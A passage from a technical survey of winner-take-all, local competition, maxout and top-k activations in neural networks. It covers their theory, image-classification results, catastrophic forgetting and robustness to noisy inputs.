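Their construction for this task needs many more gates when fewer may be active at once. For strings of 100 bits and two layers, 200 gates suffice if 101, including the output gate, may be active at once. With 11 active gates the construction needs 10,240, and with six it needs more than five million.

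Winner-take-all does the same task with 101 sums and one winner. Each position has a unit that computes x_i + y_i, and one more unit has the constant value 1.5. This last unit wins exactly if no position has two 1s. The result is consistent with the bound, because energy counts active threshold gates and the competition is not a threshold gate. Building the competition from threshold gates would require a comparison for each pair of units, and many of those gates would be active, so the number of winners alone understates the computation needed to choose them.

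### Time, noise and learning

Maass counts each gate as one unit of time, however many inputs compete. *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (Lynch, Musco and Parter, 2019) models the gate itself as a network of neurons that fire at random, with a probability that depends on their input. In its task, several of n inputs fire equally and the network has to settle on any one of them. Two inhibitory neurons can do this in an expected time proportional to log n. One stops the surplus candidates and the other keeps the winner in place, and the paper proves that a single extra neuron cannot do both within reasonable limits. With about log n inhibitors, the expected time no longer grows with n. Maass's bound does not apply here, because this network need not find the largest of n different numbers.

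Noise in the inputs imposes a cost on any circuit. Su, Chang and Lynch (2019), in *Spike-Based Winner-Take-All Computation*, considered n neurons that fire at random with fixed but unknown rates, from which a circuit has to select the k fastest. For an error probability of at most δ, they proved that the decision takes at least

((1 − δ) log(k(n − k) + 1) − 1) T

where T measures how hard it is to tell the rates apart. With k = 10 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is about 11T for 1,000 neurons and 14T for 10,000. The number of competitors thus matters much less than how similar they are. They also designed a circuit whose decision time grows at the same rate as this minimum.

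Maass's theorems prove that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. Gradient descent cannot adjust the weights of his gates directly, because even the soft gate's output changes only when two sums swap ranks, and then it jumps. Blum and Rivest (1988) showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that deciding whether a network of just three threshold gates can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm, gradient-based or not, solves every case in polynomial time. DiCicco and colleagues note that similar arguments make it NP-hard to learn functions that three anchors can represent, the number used in the XOR example. Both results concern the worst case, so training may still succeed on the data that occur in practice.

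## How do local winner-take-all blocks, maxout and channel-out networks work?

In 2013, three research groups published activations that, unlike Maass's gates, pass on the winner's value, so gradient descent can train them. In all three designs, units compete only within small blocks.

### Three ways to pass on a winner

*Compete to Compute*, by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, introduced the local winner-take-all (LWTA) block, in which only the unit with the largest pre-activation passes on its value and the others output 0. No other activation function is applied, so the winner's value can be negative. For the pair (−1, −3), the block outputs (−1, 0), whereas two ReLU units would output (0, 0). A block of two always has exactly one winner, while two ReLU units can both be active or both output 0. As with top-k, a loser receives no gradient, but it can still win later without any change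 to its own weights if training lowers the winner's value on that input.

Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, keep only the largest value of each block:

h = max(z_1, …, z_k)

In a maxout network, the whole block is called a maxout unit and its competing members are called filters. A layer of m maxout units with k filters each has m × k filters but only m outputs.

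Wang and JaJa (2013), in *From Maxout to Channel-Out*, describe channel-out, a more general scheme in which a selection function determines which units of a block pass on their values. The function can select the largest value, the smallest, or the l largest. If the whole layer is a single block and l = k, channel-out is the top-k activation. In their experiments, they always selected the largest value, which is the same rule as LWTA. They developed this rule independently and acknowledged the overlap when they finished their paper.

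The six pre-activations from the earlier examples form the pairs (3.0, −1.0), (2.0, 0.5) and (1.0, 2.5):

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| LWTA | (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 2.5) |
| Maxout | (3.0, 2.0, 2.5) |
| Channel-out, largest value | (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 2.5) |

### What the winner's identity adds

Suppose the second pair changes from (2.0, 0.5) to (0.5, 2.0). Maxout still outputs (3.0, 2.0, 2.5), so the next layer receives the same input. LWTA and channel-out now output (3.0, 0, 0, 2.0, 0, 2.5). If a unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 on the third unit and −1 on the fourth, this pair's contribution changes from 2.0 to −2.0. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, therefore describe maxout as LWTA in which all units of a block share their outgoing weights.

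Because each LWTA unit has its own outgoing weights, the next layer needs more weights than it would after maxout. If 1,000 units compete in pairs, the next layer receives 1,000 inputs from LWTA but 500 from maxout. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on whether the networks have the same number of weights or the same number of filters. Wang and JaJa tested channel-out against maxout both ways on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Their channel-out network had an error rate of 13.20%, compared with 13.27% for a maxout network with about as many weights and 15.65% for one with the same number of filters.

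Wang and JaJa also argue that separate outgoing weights help learning. If a training example calls for a lower output from a maxout unit, gradient descent lowers the winning filter's output until the runner-up overtakes it. The runner-up uses the same outgoing weights, so its output has to come down too, and the two filters may keep alternating. In a channel-out block, the new winner has its own outgoing weights, so its output may need to move in a different direction. This explanation is plausible for one example repeated many times, but Wang and JaJa did not measure how often the alternation happens in training.

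### One linear network for each pattern of winners

Leaving out the biases, we can write an LWTA network with three hidden layers as

output = W_4 D_3 W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x

where the W matrices hold the weights. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every winner and a 0 for every loser. In the six-unit example, the diagonal is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The D matrices depend on the input, but they stay the same as long as the winners do. For all inputs with the same winners, the product collapses into a single matrix, so the network computes a linear function. Each input thus selects a linear subnetwork, and the nonlinearity lies entirely in the selection.

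Three pairs have 2³ = 8 possible patterns of winners, and a layer of 500 pairs has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Training cannot fit each subnetwork separately, but the subnetworks share weights, so an update for one input also changes the subnetworks of similar inputs. ReLU and maxout networks are also linear for a fixed pattern.

The output of an LWTA block can jump when the winner changes. For example, a block may have two units with pre-activations 1 and 1 + x and outgoing weights −1 and 1. The first unit wins for negative x and contributes −1. The second wins for positive x and contributes 1 + x, so the output jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. A maxout network cannot produce such a jump, because the maximum of continuous functions is continuous.

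### Why two maxout units are enough

A single maxout unit computes the maximum of several linear functions, and any such function is convex: it can bend upwards but not downwards. For example, max(0, z) is ReLU and max(z, −z) is the absolute value. Two units are enough to overcome this restriction. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that a network with two maxout units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. The proof has three steps:

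1. A function made of finitely many linear pieces can approximate any continuous function.
2. Any continuous function of this kind is the difference between two convex ones, according to a theorem that Shuning Wang published in 2004.
3. Each of the two convex functions is the maximum of its linear pieces, which is what a maxout unit computes. The output layer then subtracts one unit from the other.

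A tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 is not convex, but

tent(x) = max(0, x + 1, 2x) − max(0, 2x)

At x = 0.5, this gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The first unit needs three filters and the second needs two. More complicated functions need more filters, and their number grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, so the theorem limits the number of units but not the size of the network.

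Wang and JaJa prove that channel-out needs only one block, and that it can also approximate functions with jumps, as measured by the mean squared error. They divide the input space into small boxes and assign one unit to each. The weights make each unit the largest within its own box, and its outgoing weight scales its value to match the target function there. Each unit therefore represents a single box, but the number of units grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten boxes along each side, three inputs need 1,000 units and six need a million.

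### How well the networks classified images

These are the test error rates from the three papers, without added training images except where noted below:

| Dataset | LWTA | Maxout | Channel-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), pixel positions ignored | 1.28% | 0.94% | – |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.57% | 0.45% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 11.68% | 13.20% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | – | 38.57% | 36.59% |
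| SVHN (house numbers) | – | 2.47% | – |
| STL-10 (ten classes, more varied images) | – | – | 30.5% |

The maxout results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN were the best published at the time, and channel-out then set new records on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. But the columns differ in more than the activation function, because maxout and channel-out used dropout, which randomly omits units during training to improve generalisation, and LWTA did not. On the first MNIST task, LWTA did better than earlier ReLU networks without dropout (1.43%) and about as well as ReLU networks with dropout in the hidden layers (1.30%).

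Other training choices affected the results about as much. Goodfellow and colleagues first set aside validation images for tuning, then added them to the training data and retrained their CIFAR networks. Without retraining, the errors were 13.2% on CIFAR-10 and 41.48% on CIFAR-100. Wang and JaJa randomly flipped the training images for CIFAR-100 and STL-10, while Goodfellow and colleagues report no such step for CIFAR-100. The two-point advantage of channel-out may therefore have little to do with the winner's identity. In a separate test with smaller networks of similar size, Wang and JaJa found that maxout did better with ten classes and channel-out did better with more.

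Goodfellow and colleagues isolated the effect of adding a constant 0 to each maxout competition, which is equivalent to applying ReLU before taking the maximum. Without the constant, all but two of the 2,400 filters in a maxout network won on at least one training example. Adding it left 17.6% of the filters in one layer and 39.2% in the other unused. In their best MNIST set-up, the constant raised the validation error from 1.04% to over 1.2%.

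Srivastava and colleagues also tested LWTA on Amazon product reviews. In an influential experiment, they tested whether an LWTA network forgets its first task when it learns a second.

### Patterns of winners as codes

If each input selects a subnetwork, the pattern of winners may reveal what kind of input it is. *Compete to Compute* tested this on MNIST by listing, for each digit, the units that were active on at least 90% of its images. The lists for different digits overlapped much less after training than before. In the trained network, similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more units than 1 and 2 did.

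The 2014 paper by Srivastava and colleagues discarded the activation values altogether. It recorded each unit of the last hidden layer as 1 if active and 0 if not, so the six-unit example becomes 101001. For maxout, a 1 marks the winning filter, although the next layer never receives that information. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test image according to the training images with the most similar patterns:

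| Dataset and network | Error of the network | Error from patterns alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| MNIST, LWTA | 1.42% | 1.54% |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.16% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.94% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.49% | 43.63% |
| ImageNet, convolutional network (five guesses) | 13.5% | 20.38% |

The patterns contain nearly all the information that the network uses to classify the digits in MNIST, but they lose much of the information it uses on CIFAR-100. With the full activation values, the same classifier had an error of 37.54% on CIFAR-100, about six percentage points lower than with the patterns alone, because the values also include how strongly the winners respond. The ReLU patterns worked as well as the LWTA ones on MNIST, which suggests that explicit competition is not necessary to produce informative patterns. Because the classifier compares whole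 patterns, its results don't show whether any single unit has a clear meaning.

The patterns of active units formed early in training. In the run that Srivastava and colleagues tracked, the average unit at first switched between active and inactive on about 20% of the images from one pass through the data to the next. After about three passes, this rate settled below 5%, and training mostly fine-tuned subnetworks that were already matched to particular images.

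They also used the patterns to search ImageNet for images of the same class as a query image. Mean average precision, which measures how highly the search ranks correct images, was 58.3 for the first five results and 46.7 for the first 100. DiffHash, a method trained on pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar, scored 61.0 and 49.5. The patterns needed no extra training. At 4,096 bits each, the patterns for more than a million images took up about 0.5 gigabytes. Storing the activations as 32-bit numbers would take 32 times as much space.

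Some researchers now train networks specifically to produce such codes. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes a method that Sá-Couto and Wichert published in 2023 for storing images in an associative memory, which retrieves a stored pattern from a partial or noisy copy. Only the winner in each block outputs a 1, and the outputs of all the blocks together form the code. The learning rule uses only the input and the block's winner, much as in competitive learning, with no error signal from a task.

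### Drawing the winner at random

Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, use a stochastic version of LWTA and claim that it makes the units of vision networks easier to interpret. Instead of always selecting the largest value, a block draws its winner at random with the softmax probabilities

P(unit j wins) = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_U))

where U is the number of units in the block. In the six-unit example, the larger value wins with a probability of 98% in the first pair and 82% in each of the others. All three win together about 66% of the time, so the same input often activates different units. A random draw has no gradient, so during training the network passes on one sampled winner but computes the gradient as if it had used a smooth mixture of the units. The training objective also penalises winning probabilities that differ from an even split.

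Panousis and Chatzis replaced the usual activation function, GELU, in the MLP layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and trained it on ImageNet. The number of weights stayed the same:

| Units per block | Active units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No competition (GELU) | about 98% in the last MLP layer | 72.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% |
| 16 | 6.2% | 71.1% |
| 24 | 4.1% | 70.5% |

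The accuracy loss is small for such sparse activity. However, the 98% for GELU exaggerates the contrast, because GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, rarely outputs exactly zero, so the count includes many units with values near zero. In a convolutional network trained on photographs of places, blocks of eight reduced accuracy from 52.25% to 49.5%.

To label the units, Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They recorded each unit's activations over a set of images and labeled the unit with the concept whose CLIP scores followed the most similar pattern. In the last MLP layer, the labels were closer to the names of the ImageNet classes with blocks of 16 than with GELU. With the concept list from the Broden dataset, for example, the average similarity was 0.646 with the blocks and 0.625 with GELU. This advantage held for all eight combinations of images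 and concepts under one matching method, but not under the other.

A second test measured the percentage of units that received exactly the right class name. The average rose only from 78.00% to 78.30%, and the test covers the final classification layer, whose units already correspond to classes. The paper's larger gain, about ten points, comes from comparing a competitive transformer with a convolutional network, which has a different design.

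For one image, apparently of a white dog, the most active units with blocks of 16 had labels such as "fluffy/white appearance" and "large/fluffy white dog", but also "egret". With blocks of eight, the second most active unit had the label "a cucumber plant". Having only 48 active units to check, instead of more than 700, helps the reader. But the method gives every unit its best-matching label, even if the unit responds to several unrelated things, so it cannot show that units are monosemantic. *CoSy* (2024) adds that the labels come from CLIP, which is hard to interpret.

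Later work has applied stochastic blocks to continual learning and tabular data. *Continual Deep Learning on the Edge via Stochastic Local Competition among Subnetworks* (2024) describes networks that learn separate winning probabilities for each task, and *Transformers with Stochastic Competition for Tabular Data Modelling* (2024) describes networks that average their predictions over several random draws.

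*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) analyses a network that contains a layer of winner-take-all blocks and has to solve many tasks at once. It concludes that if the inputs vary in a few hidden categories, such as shape and colour, these categories can be recovered from the winners of an optimal network. One block would then indicate the shape and another the colour. The result concerns optimal networks, and training may stop at a worse solution. In the paper's simulations, softmax blocks tended to produce no clear winner, so the experiments used hard competition with the same kind of random sampling as *DISCOVER*, together with a high learning rate to encourage exploration.

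## Does competition between units reduce catastrophic forgetting?

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) dates its first description to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into training, and regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Architectural methods, which include competition between units, change the network itself.

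### How different winners could protect an old task

A losing unit outputs 0 and receives no gradient, so gradient descent changes neither its outgoing nor its incoming weights. If a second task has different winners from the first, training on it should therefore not change the weights used for the first task.

Suppose that each input selects k of n units at random. Each winner on one input then has a probability of k/n of also winning on another, so the expected number of shared winners is

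k × k/n = k²/n

If each input's winners are chosen independently and uniformly at random, two inputs share an average of 0.1 winners in a layer with 1,000 units and ten winners, and about 90% of input pairs share none. In a local winner-take-all (LWTA) layer with 500 blocks of two units, two inputs share an average of 250 winners, or half of each input's winners.

However, a task consists of many inputs. If each input had its own random set of ten winners, 100 inputs would involve 63% of the 1,000 units, and 500 inputs would involve 99%. Learning the second task can avoid disrupting the first only if inputs share winners within a task but not between tasks.

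Learned sets of winning units often overlap more than random ones. Similar inputs produce similar pre-activations, different tasks may need the same features, and a unit with large weights can win on almost any input. If unit j wins with probability p_j on the first task and q_j on the second, the expected overlap is the sum of p_j q_j over all units. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 units fill nine of the ten winning places on both tasks, the other 900 fill the last, and the units within each group win equally often. The expected overlap is then about 0.81, eight times the value for random sets. Training can also reduce the overlap, down to zero if each task has its own units. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses a similar measure of overlap to derive bounds on how much a different type of network retains.

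A network can forget the first task even when the two tasks have entirely separate winners. Training on the second task can raise a unit's pre-activation on inputs from the first. If that unit displaces an old winner, the output changes even though the old winner's weights have not changed.

### Activation sharpening

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) argued that overlap between hidden activation patterns causes forgetting. French measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations for each unit and averaging over the units. For example, the overlap between (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1.0, 0.2) is 0.3.

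His remedy, activation sharpening, is a gentle form of top-k. It moves the activation A of the k most active units towards 1 and that of the others towards 0:

A_new = A + α(1 − A) for the k most active units

A_new = A − αA for the others

With α = 0.2, which French used, an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if the unit is one of the k most active and falls to 0.48 if it is not. Alongside ordinary backpropagation, the network adjusts the unit's incoming weights to reduce the difference between the old and new activations.

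French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations between patterns, then on one more. When he tested an old association, the network did very badly at first, so he counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn it. These are the averages over 20 runs, each of which he stopped after 500 cycles at most:

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
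| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French suggested using the smallest k that gives more sets of k units than there are inputs. Eight units form only eight sets of one but 28 sets of two, so for eleven associations the rule gives k = 2, which also worked best. Because there were fewer units than associations, some associations had to share units, so pairs of units suited this task better than single winners. French expected sharpening to worsen generalisation, because less information passes through the hidden layer, but he did not measure this.

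### The digit test and its critics

In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. Each network had three hidden layers, with either 500 LWTA pairs or 1,000 ordinary units per layer. After the first task, they stored the output layer's weights and replaced them with random ones for the second. They then restored the stored weights and tested the network on the first task again:

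| Activation | Error before second task | Error after second task |
|---|---|---|
| LWTA | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| ReLU | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38% | 57.84% |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Restoring the output weights protected part of the network from forgetting and also identified the task, so the network had to choose among only five digits. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, called the experiment "not quite correct" in a published review. The overlap calculation does not fully explain the result, because half the units are active in an LWTA layer of pairs, and one would expect the same proportion in an untrained ReLU layer.

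Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, objected that the digit test used a single pair of tasks, one training method and the same settings for every network. They compared sigmoid, ReLU, LWTA and maxout, each with and without dropout, and tried 25 random settings for each of the eight combinations. They used three pairs of tasks:

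- **Same task in a new format:** MNIST digits with the pixels in two different orders.
- **Similar tasks:** judging whether Amazon reviews are positive, for two categories of product.
- **Dissimilar tasks:** Amazon reviews and two classes of MNIST digits.

For each combination, they plotted the lowest new-task error that any of its networks reached at each level of old-task error. For reordered pixels, LWTA without dropout was worse than everything except sigmoid over most of the curve. It was the worst of all eight combinations on the similar tasks, but had the lowest new-task error on the dissimilar tasks. They rejected the idea that LWTA resists forgetting in general.

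Dropout helped with every activation function and every pair of tasks. This may be partly because the best networks with dropout were often larger, which gave them more capacity for both tasks. But on the dissimilar tasks, they were mostly smaller. Maxout with dropout was the only combination that was among the best somewhere on the curve for all three pairs. *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also found that LWTA did about as well as ReLU. Maxout did better than both, possibly because it has more weights, but worse than methods designed to prevent forgetting.

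### Sparse distributed memory

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested a much stricter form of competition than LWTA with pairs, in which ten of 1,000 units win. They based it on Pentti Kanerva's 1988 memory model, which French had already cited as an example of low overlap. Kanerva's memory typically has a million locations and stores each pattern in about 1,000 of them. By the formula above, two random sets of that size would share one location on average.

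The SDMLP network has one hidden layer. It subtracts the (k+1)th largest activation from the k largest and sets the rest to zero. For the values (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5) and k = 2, the output is (1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). SDMLP has no biases and no negative weights, and it scales the input and each unit's weight vector to length 1. All units are active at the start of training, and k then falls gradually to its final value.

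The main test, Split CIFAR-10, divides the ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. The network trains on each task for 2,000 passes through its data and must then choose among all ten classes, without being told the task. A network that remembers only the last task scores at most about 20%. These are the final accuracies with 1,000 units:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | MNIST, 5 tasks |
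|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 21% | – | 21% |
| Top-k alone, k = 10 | 29% | 11% | 22% |
| SDMLP, k = 10 | 63% | 39% | 53% |
| SDMLP, k = 1 | 70% | 32% | 69% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 67% | 12% | 61% |
| Memory aware synapses (MAS) | 69% | 24% | 49% |
| SDMLP (k = 10) with EWC | 83% | 42% | 83% |

Top-k alone therefore helps very little. Dropout, the most reliable method in the 2013 comparison, scored only 21% on Split CIFAR-10.

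Bricken and colleagues also changed one part of SDMLP at a time, starting from the version that scored 63%:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Add momentum to gradient descent | 54% |
| Keep the winners' full values instead of subtracting | 38% |
| Use the final k from the start | 35% |
| Use Adam, a common optimiser | 23% |
| Stop scaling inputs and weights to length 1 | 20% |
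| Add biases to the hidden layer | 20% |
| Add biases to the output layer | 20% |

Without scaling, 13 units with very large weights won on inputs from every task, and each new task overwrote those weights. This is an extreme case of the uneven winning probabilities described above. Separately, training raised the output biases for the current classes until the network hardly ever predicted an old one. In that case, the hidden layer may still contain old knowledge.

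All these variants kept the competition, so they don't show how well the other parts would work without it. But a smaller k generally reduced forgetting, which suggests that competition helps. A smaller k also lowered accuracy in the initial training, much as French had expected.

The units also became more specialised. For each unit, Bricken and colleagues measured the entropy of the classes on which it was active, which is higher if the unit responds to more classes. The average was 0.99 for SDMLP, 1.48 for top-k alone and 2.25 for ReLU. If they used natural logarithms, these averages correspond to about 2.7, 4.4 and 9.5 equally common classes per unit. Units that respond to fewer classes are less likely to be active in several tasks. A unit that responds to a single class can still be polysemantic, however, because a class can have several features.

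### Pretrained features and task labels

In the two CIFAR tests, SDMLP learned from 256 numbers per image, produced by a separate network that had been trained on ImageNet and then frozen. SDMLP's own layer was also trained on ImageNet before the first task. Without pretraining SDMLP's own layer, accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to 56% for 1,000 units and k = 1, compared with 52% for EWC. Without the frozen network, SDMLP scored 33% and EWC 19%, although Bricken and colleagues had not retuned EWC for pixels. Even a network trained on pixels with all the classes at once reached only 53%.

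Pretrained features thus account for much of the high accuracy, but SDMLP still has some advantage without them. A bigger limitation is that the features have to stay fixed. When Bricken and colleagues trained SDMLP layers together with the image network, many units died and the network failed to learn continually. They suspect that the units could not adapt as quickly as the features changed.

Task labels can have an even larger effect. Active Dendrites, a 2022 method by Iyer and others, uses top-k and gives each unit extra inputs that respond to a signal about the current task. In the MNIST test above, which provides no task labels, Bricken and colleagues measured only 20% accuracy for this method. Its success in earlier tests with labels is therefore weak evidence that top-k reduces forgetting. *Context Channel Capacity* compared eight methods on the same dataset and found that only those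 with a pathway for task information avoided substantial forgetting.

### Comparison with regularisation and replay

EWC, the best-known regularisation method, adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i estimates how important it was for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on reordered and rotated MNIST digits, at a slight cost to learning new tasks. It has to store additional values for each weight and usually needs to know when a task ends, whereas SDMLP needs neither.

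SDMLP with k = 1 was only slightly better than EWC and MAS on Split CIFAR-10, but its advantage was larger on CIFAR-100 with 50 tasks. The comparison depends heavily on tuning. In a short test, Bricken and colleagues tuned EWC and raised its accuracy on MNIST from about 20% in earlier work to 63%. That result also seems hard to reconcile with the theory in *Context Channel Capacity*, which predicts maximal forgetting for EWC.

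Competition works well with regularisation because competition limits which units learn, while regularisation limits which weights change. With 10,000 units, the combination reached 86% accuracy on Split CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for a network trained on all classes at once. Bricken and colleagues did not test replay, which requires stored examples from old tasks but could also be combined with top-k.

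### Interference within one task

Forgetting can also occur within a single task. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the future reward of each action in each situation. If two similar situations lead to very different future rewards, an update for one can spoil the prediction for the other.

Rafati and Noelle tested this with their k-winners rule in Puddle-world, where an agent crosses a square to reach a corner while avoiding puddles. The network had 220 hidden units and 22 winners, so two random sets of winners would share 2.2 units on average. Losing units had low but nonzero activity, so they could still learn a little.

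With competition, the agent reached the goal from 99.9% of starting points over 20 runs, compared with 99.0% without it, and its routes were significantly closer to optimal. The advantage was clearer in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-link robot above a bar. Only the network with competition learned the optimal behaviour. The ordinary network used sigmoid units, which also did worst in the digit test, so a ReLU network might have narrowed the gap.

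### Language models

Recent work on language models uses a related idea. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used models with memory layers, which are large tables of learned vectors. Each token reads only the few rows that match it best, a form of top-k. When the model learned new facts, they updated only a small part of the table. They then measured how far its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions, had fallen:

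| Method | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Updating selected memory rows | 11% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 71% |
| Updating all weights | 89% |

The model with selected rows learned as many new facts as the others. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear advantage after adding memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Training on medical exam questions raised the model's accuracy on them by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of its earlier abilities stayed within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full finetuning caused more forgetting but also larger gains on the exam.

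*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) compares two rules for choosing which rows to update. One, based on TF-IDF, a formula from text search, favours rows that are used often for the new data and rarely for other text. The other, based on how much the pattern of row use differs from normal, led to less forgetting when the new data gave only a weak training signal. Both rules protect rows that are important for other text, whereas a top-k activation allows every winning unit to be updated. The results therefore support sparse updates in language models, but they don't show whether top-k in the MLP layers would reduce forgetting by itself.

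## Does keeping only the k strongest units make a network robust to noise and to attack?

The overlap between the sets of winners for different inputs affects robustness to noise as well as forgetting. If a layer can recognise a pattern from only some of its winners, a noisy input may still lead to the right answer. This helps only if unrelated patterns rarely share that many winners by chance. Ahmad and Scheinkman worked out when this condition holds and tested sparse networks on noisy images and speech.

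### Why sparse patterns rarely match by accident

Suppose that every pattern in a layer of n units has a active units, and that two patterns match if they share at least θ of them. For any given pattern, the number of patterns that share exactly b active units with it is

C(a, b) × C(n − a, a − b)

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. C(a, b) counts the choices of shared units, and C(n − a, a − b) counts the choices for the rest. To get the probability of an accidental match, we add up these numbers from b = θ to b = a and divide by C(n, a), the number of all possible patterns.

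For example, suppose each pattern has four active units and two patterns match if they share at least two of them. Of the 210 possible patterns in a layer of ten units, 90 share two active units with a given pattern, 24 share three and one shares all four, so 115 (55%) match. The proportion falls to 0.7% in a layer of 100 units and to 0.007% in a layer of 1,000.

In Ahmad and Scheinkman's main example, with 24 active units and a threshold of 12, the calculated chance that a random pattern matches by accident is about 1 in 800 with 100 units and about 3 in 10¹⁵ with 1,000 units. Adding units does not help if the patterns are dense. If half of all units are active, a random pattern shares 12 of the 24 on average, however large the layer is, and matches by accident almost 60% of the time.

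The calculation assumes that all patterns are equally likely. If a network mostly receives the same ten patterns, two random inputs match about 10% of the time, whatever the size of the layer. The calculation also treats units as either on or off, but real units output a range of values, and one very large value can produce a match by itself. In simulations, Ahmad and Scheinkman found that accidental matches became more common as the inputs grew relative to the weights. Overly large weights caused a similar problem in continual-learning tests by Bricken and colleagues.

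The argument favours a combinatorial code over one unit per feature, because noise that displaced a feature's only unit would delete the feature.

### A k-winners layer with boosting

Ahmad and Scheinkman built layers to suit this theory. In their fully connected layers, each unit receives input from a random subset of the previous layer, usually 30% or 40%, and its other weights stay at zero throughout training. A top-k activation replaces ReLU. After training, they raised k by 50%, which slightly improved accuracy.

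Because a few dominant units would reduce the variety of patterns, they also added boosting, which makes it easier for rarely active units to win. Each unit keeps a running average of how often it wins, its duty cycle:

d_j(t) = (1 − α) d_j(t − 1) + α w_j(t)

where w_j(t) is 1 if unit j wins at step t and 0 if it does not, and α sets how quickly the average changes. The layer multiplies the unit's pre-activation by

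b_j = exp(β (k/N − d_j))

where k/N is the target rate, at which all N units would win equally often, and β is the strength of the boost. The boosted scores only determine the winners. Each winner then passes on its original value, so boosting doesn't distort the output directly.

With a target of 0.1 and β = 1.5, the factors are as follows:

| Unit wins on | Factor | Score if pre-activation is 1.0 | Score if pre-activation is −1.0 |
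|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of inputs | 1.13 | 1.13 | −1.13 |
| 10% of inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 40% of inputs | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

With boosting, a unit that wins on 40% of inputs needs a pre-activation about 77% higher to beat a unit that wins on 2%. Boosting holds back dominant units much more than it helps inactive ones, since the boost factor is 0.26 for a unit that always wins and only 1.16 for one that never wins.

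When pre-activations are negative, multiplying by the boost factor has the opposite of the intended effect. It lowers the rarely active unit to −1.13 and raises the dominant one to −0.64. This makes no difference as long as at least k units have positive values, because the factor never changes a sign and the negative units are not selected anyway. But boosting is limited as a remedy for dead units, because it cannot help a unit whose pre-activation is negative on every input. DeSieno's conscience adds a bonus instead of multiplying, so it can help regardless of the sign.

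### Noisy digits and speech

Ahmad and Scheinkman added noise to MNIST digit images by setting randomly chosen pixels to nearly white. They tested the networks on 10,000 images at each of 11 noise levels, from 0% to 50% of the pixels, and counted the correct answers across all levels, so the maximum is 110,000. The table converts their counts into average accuracy. All the networks have two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by one fully connected hidden layer. The filters always have dense weights, so "sparse weights" refers only to the hidden layer.

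| Top-k in the convolutional layers | Top-k in the hidden layer | Sparse weights | Accuracy without noise | Average over all noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| Yes | No | No | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 98.9% | 64.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.3% |

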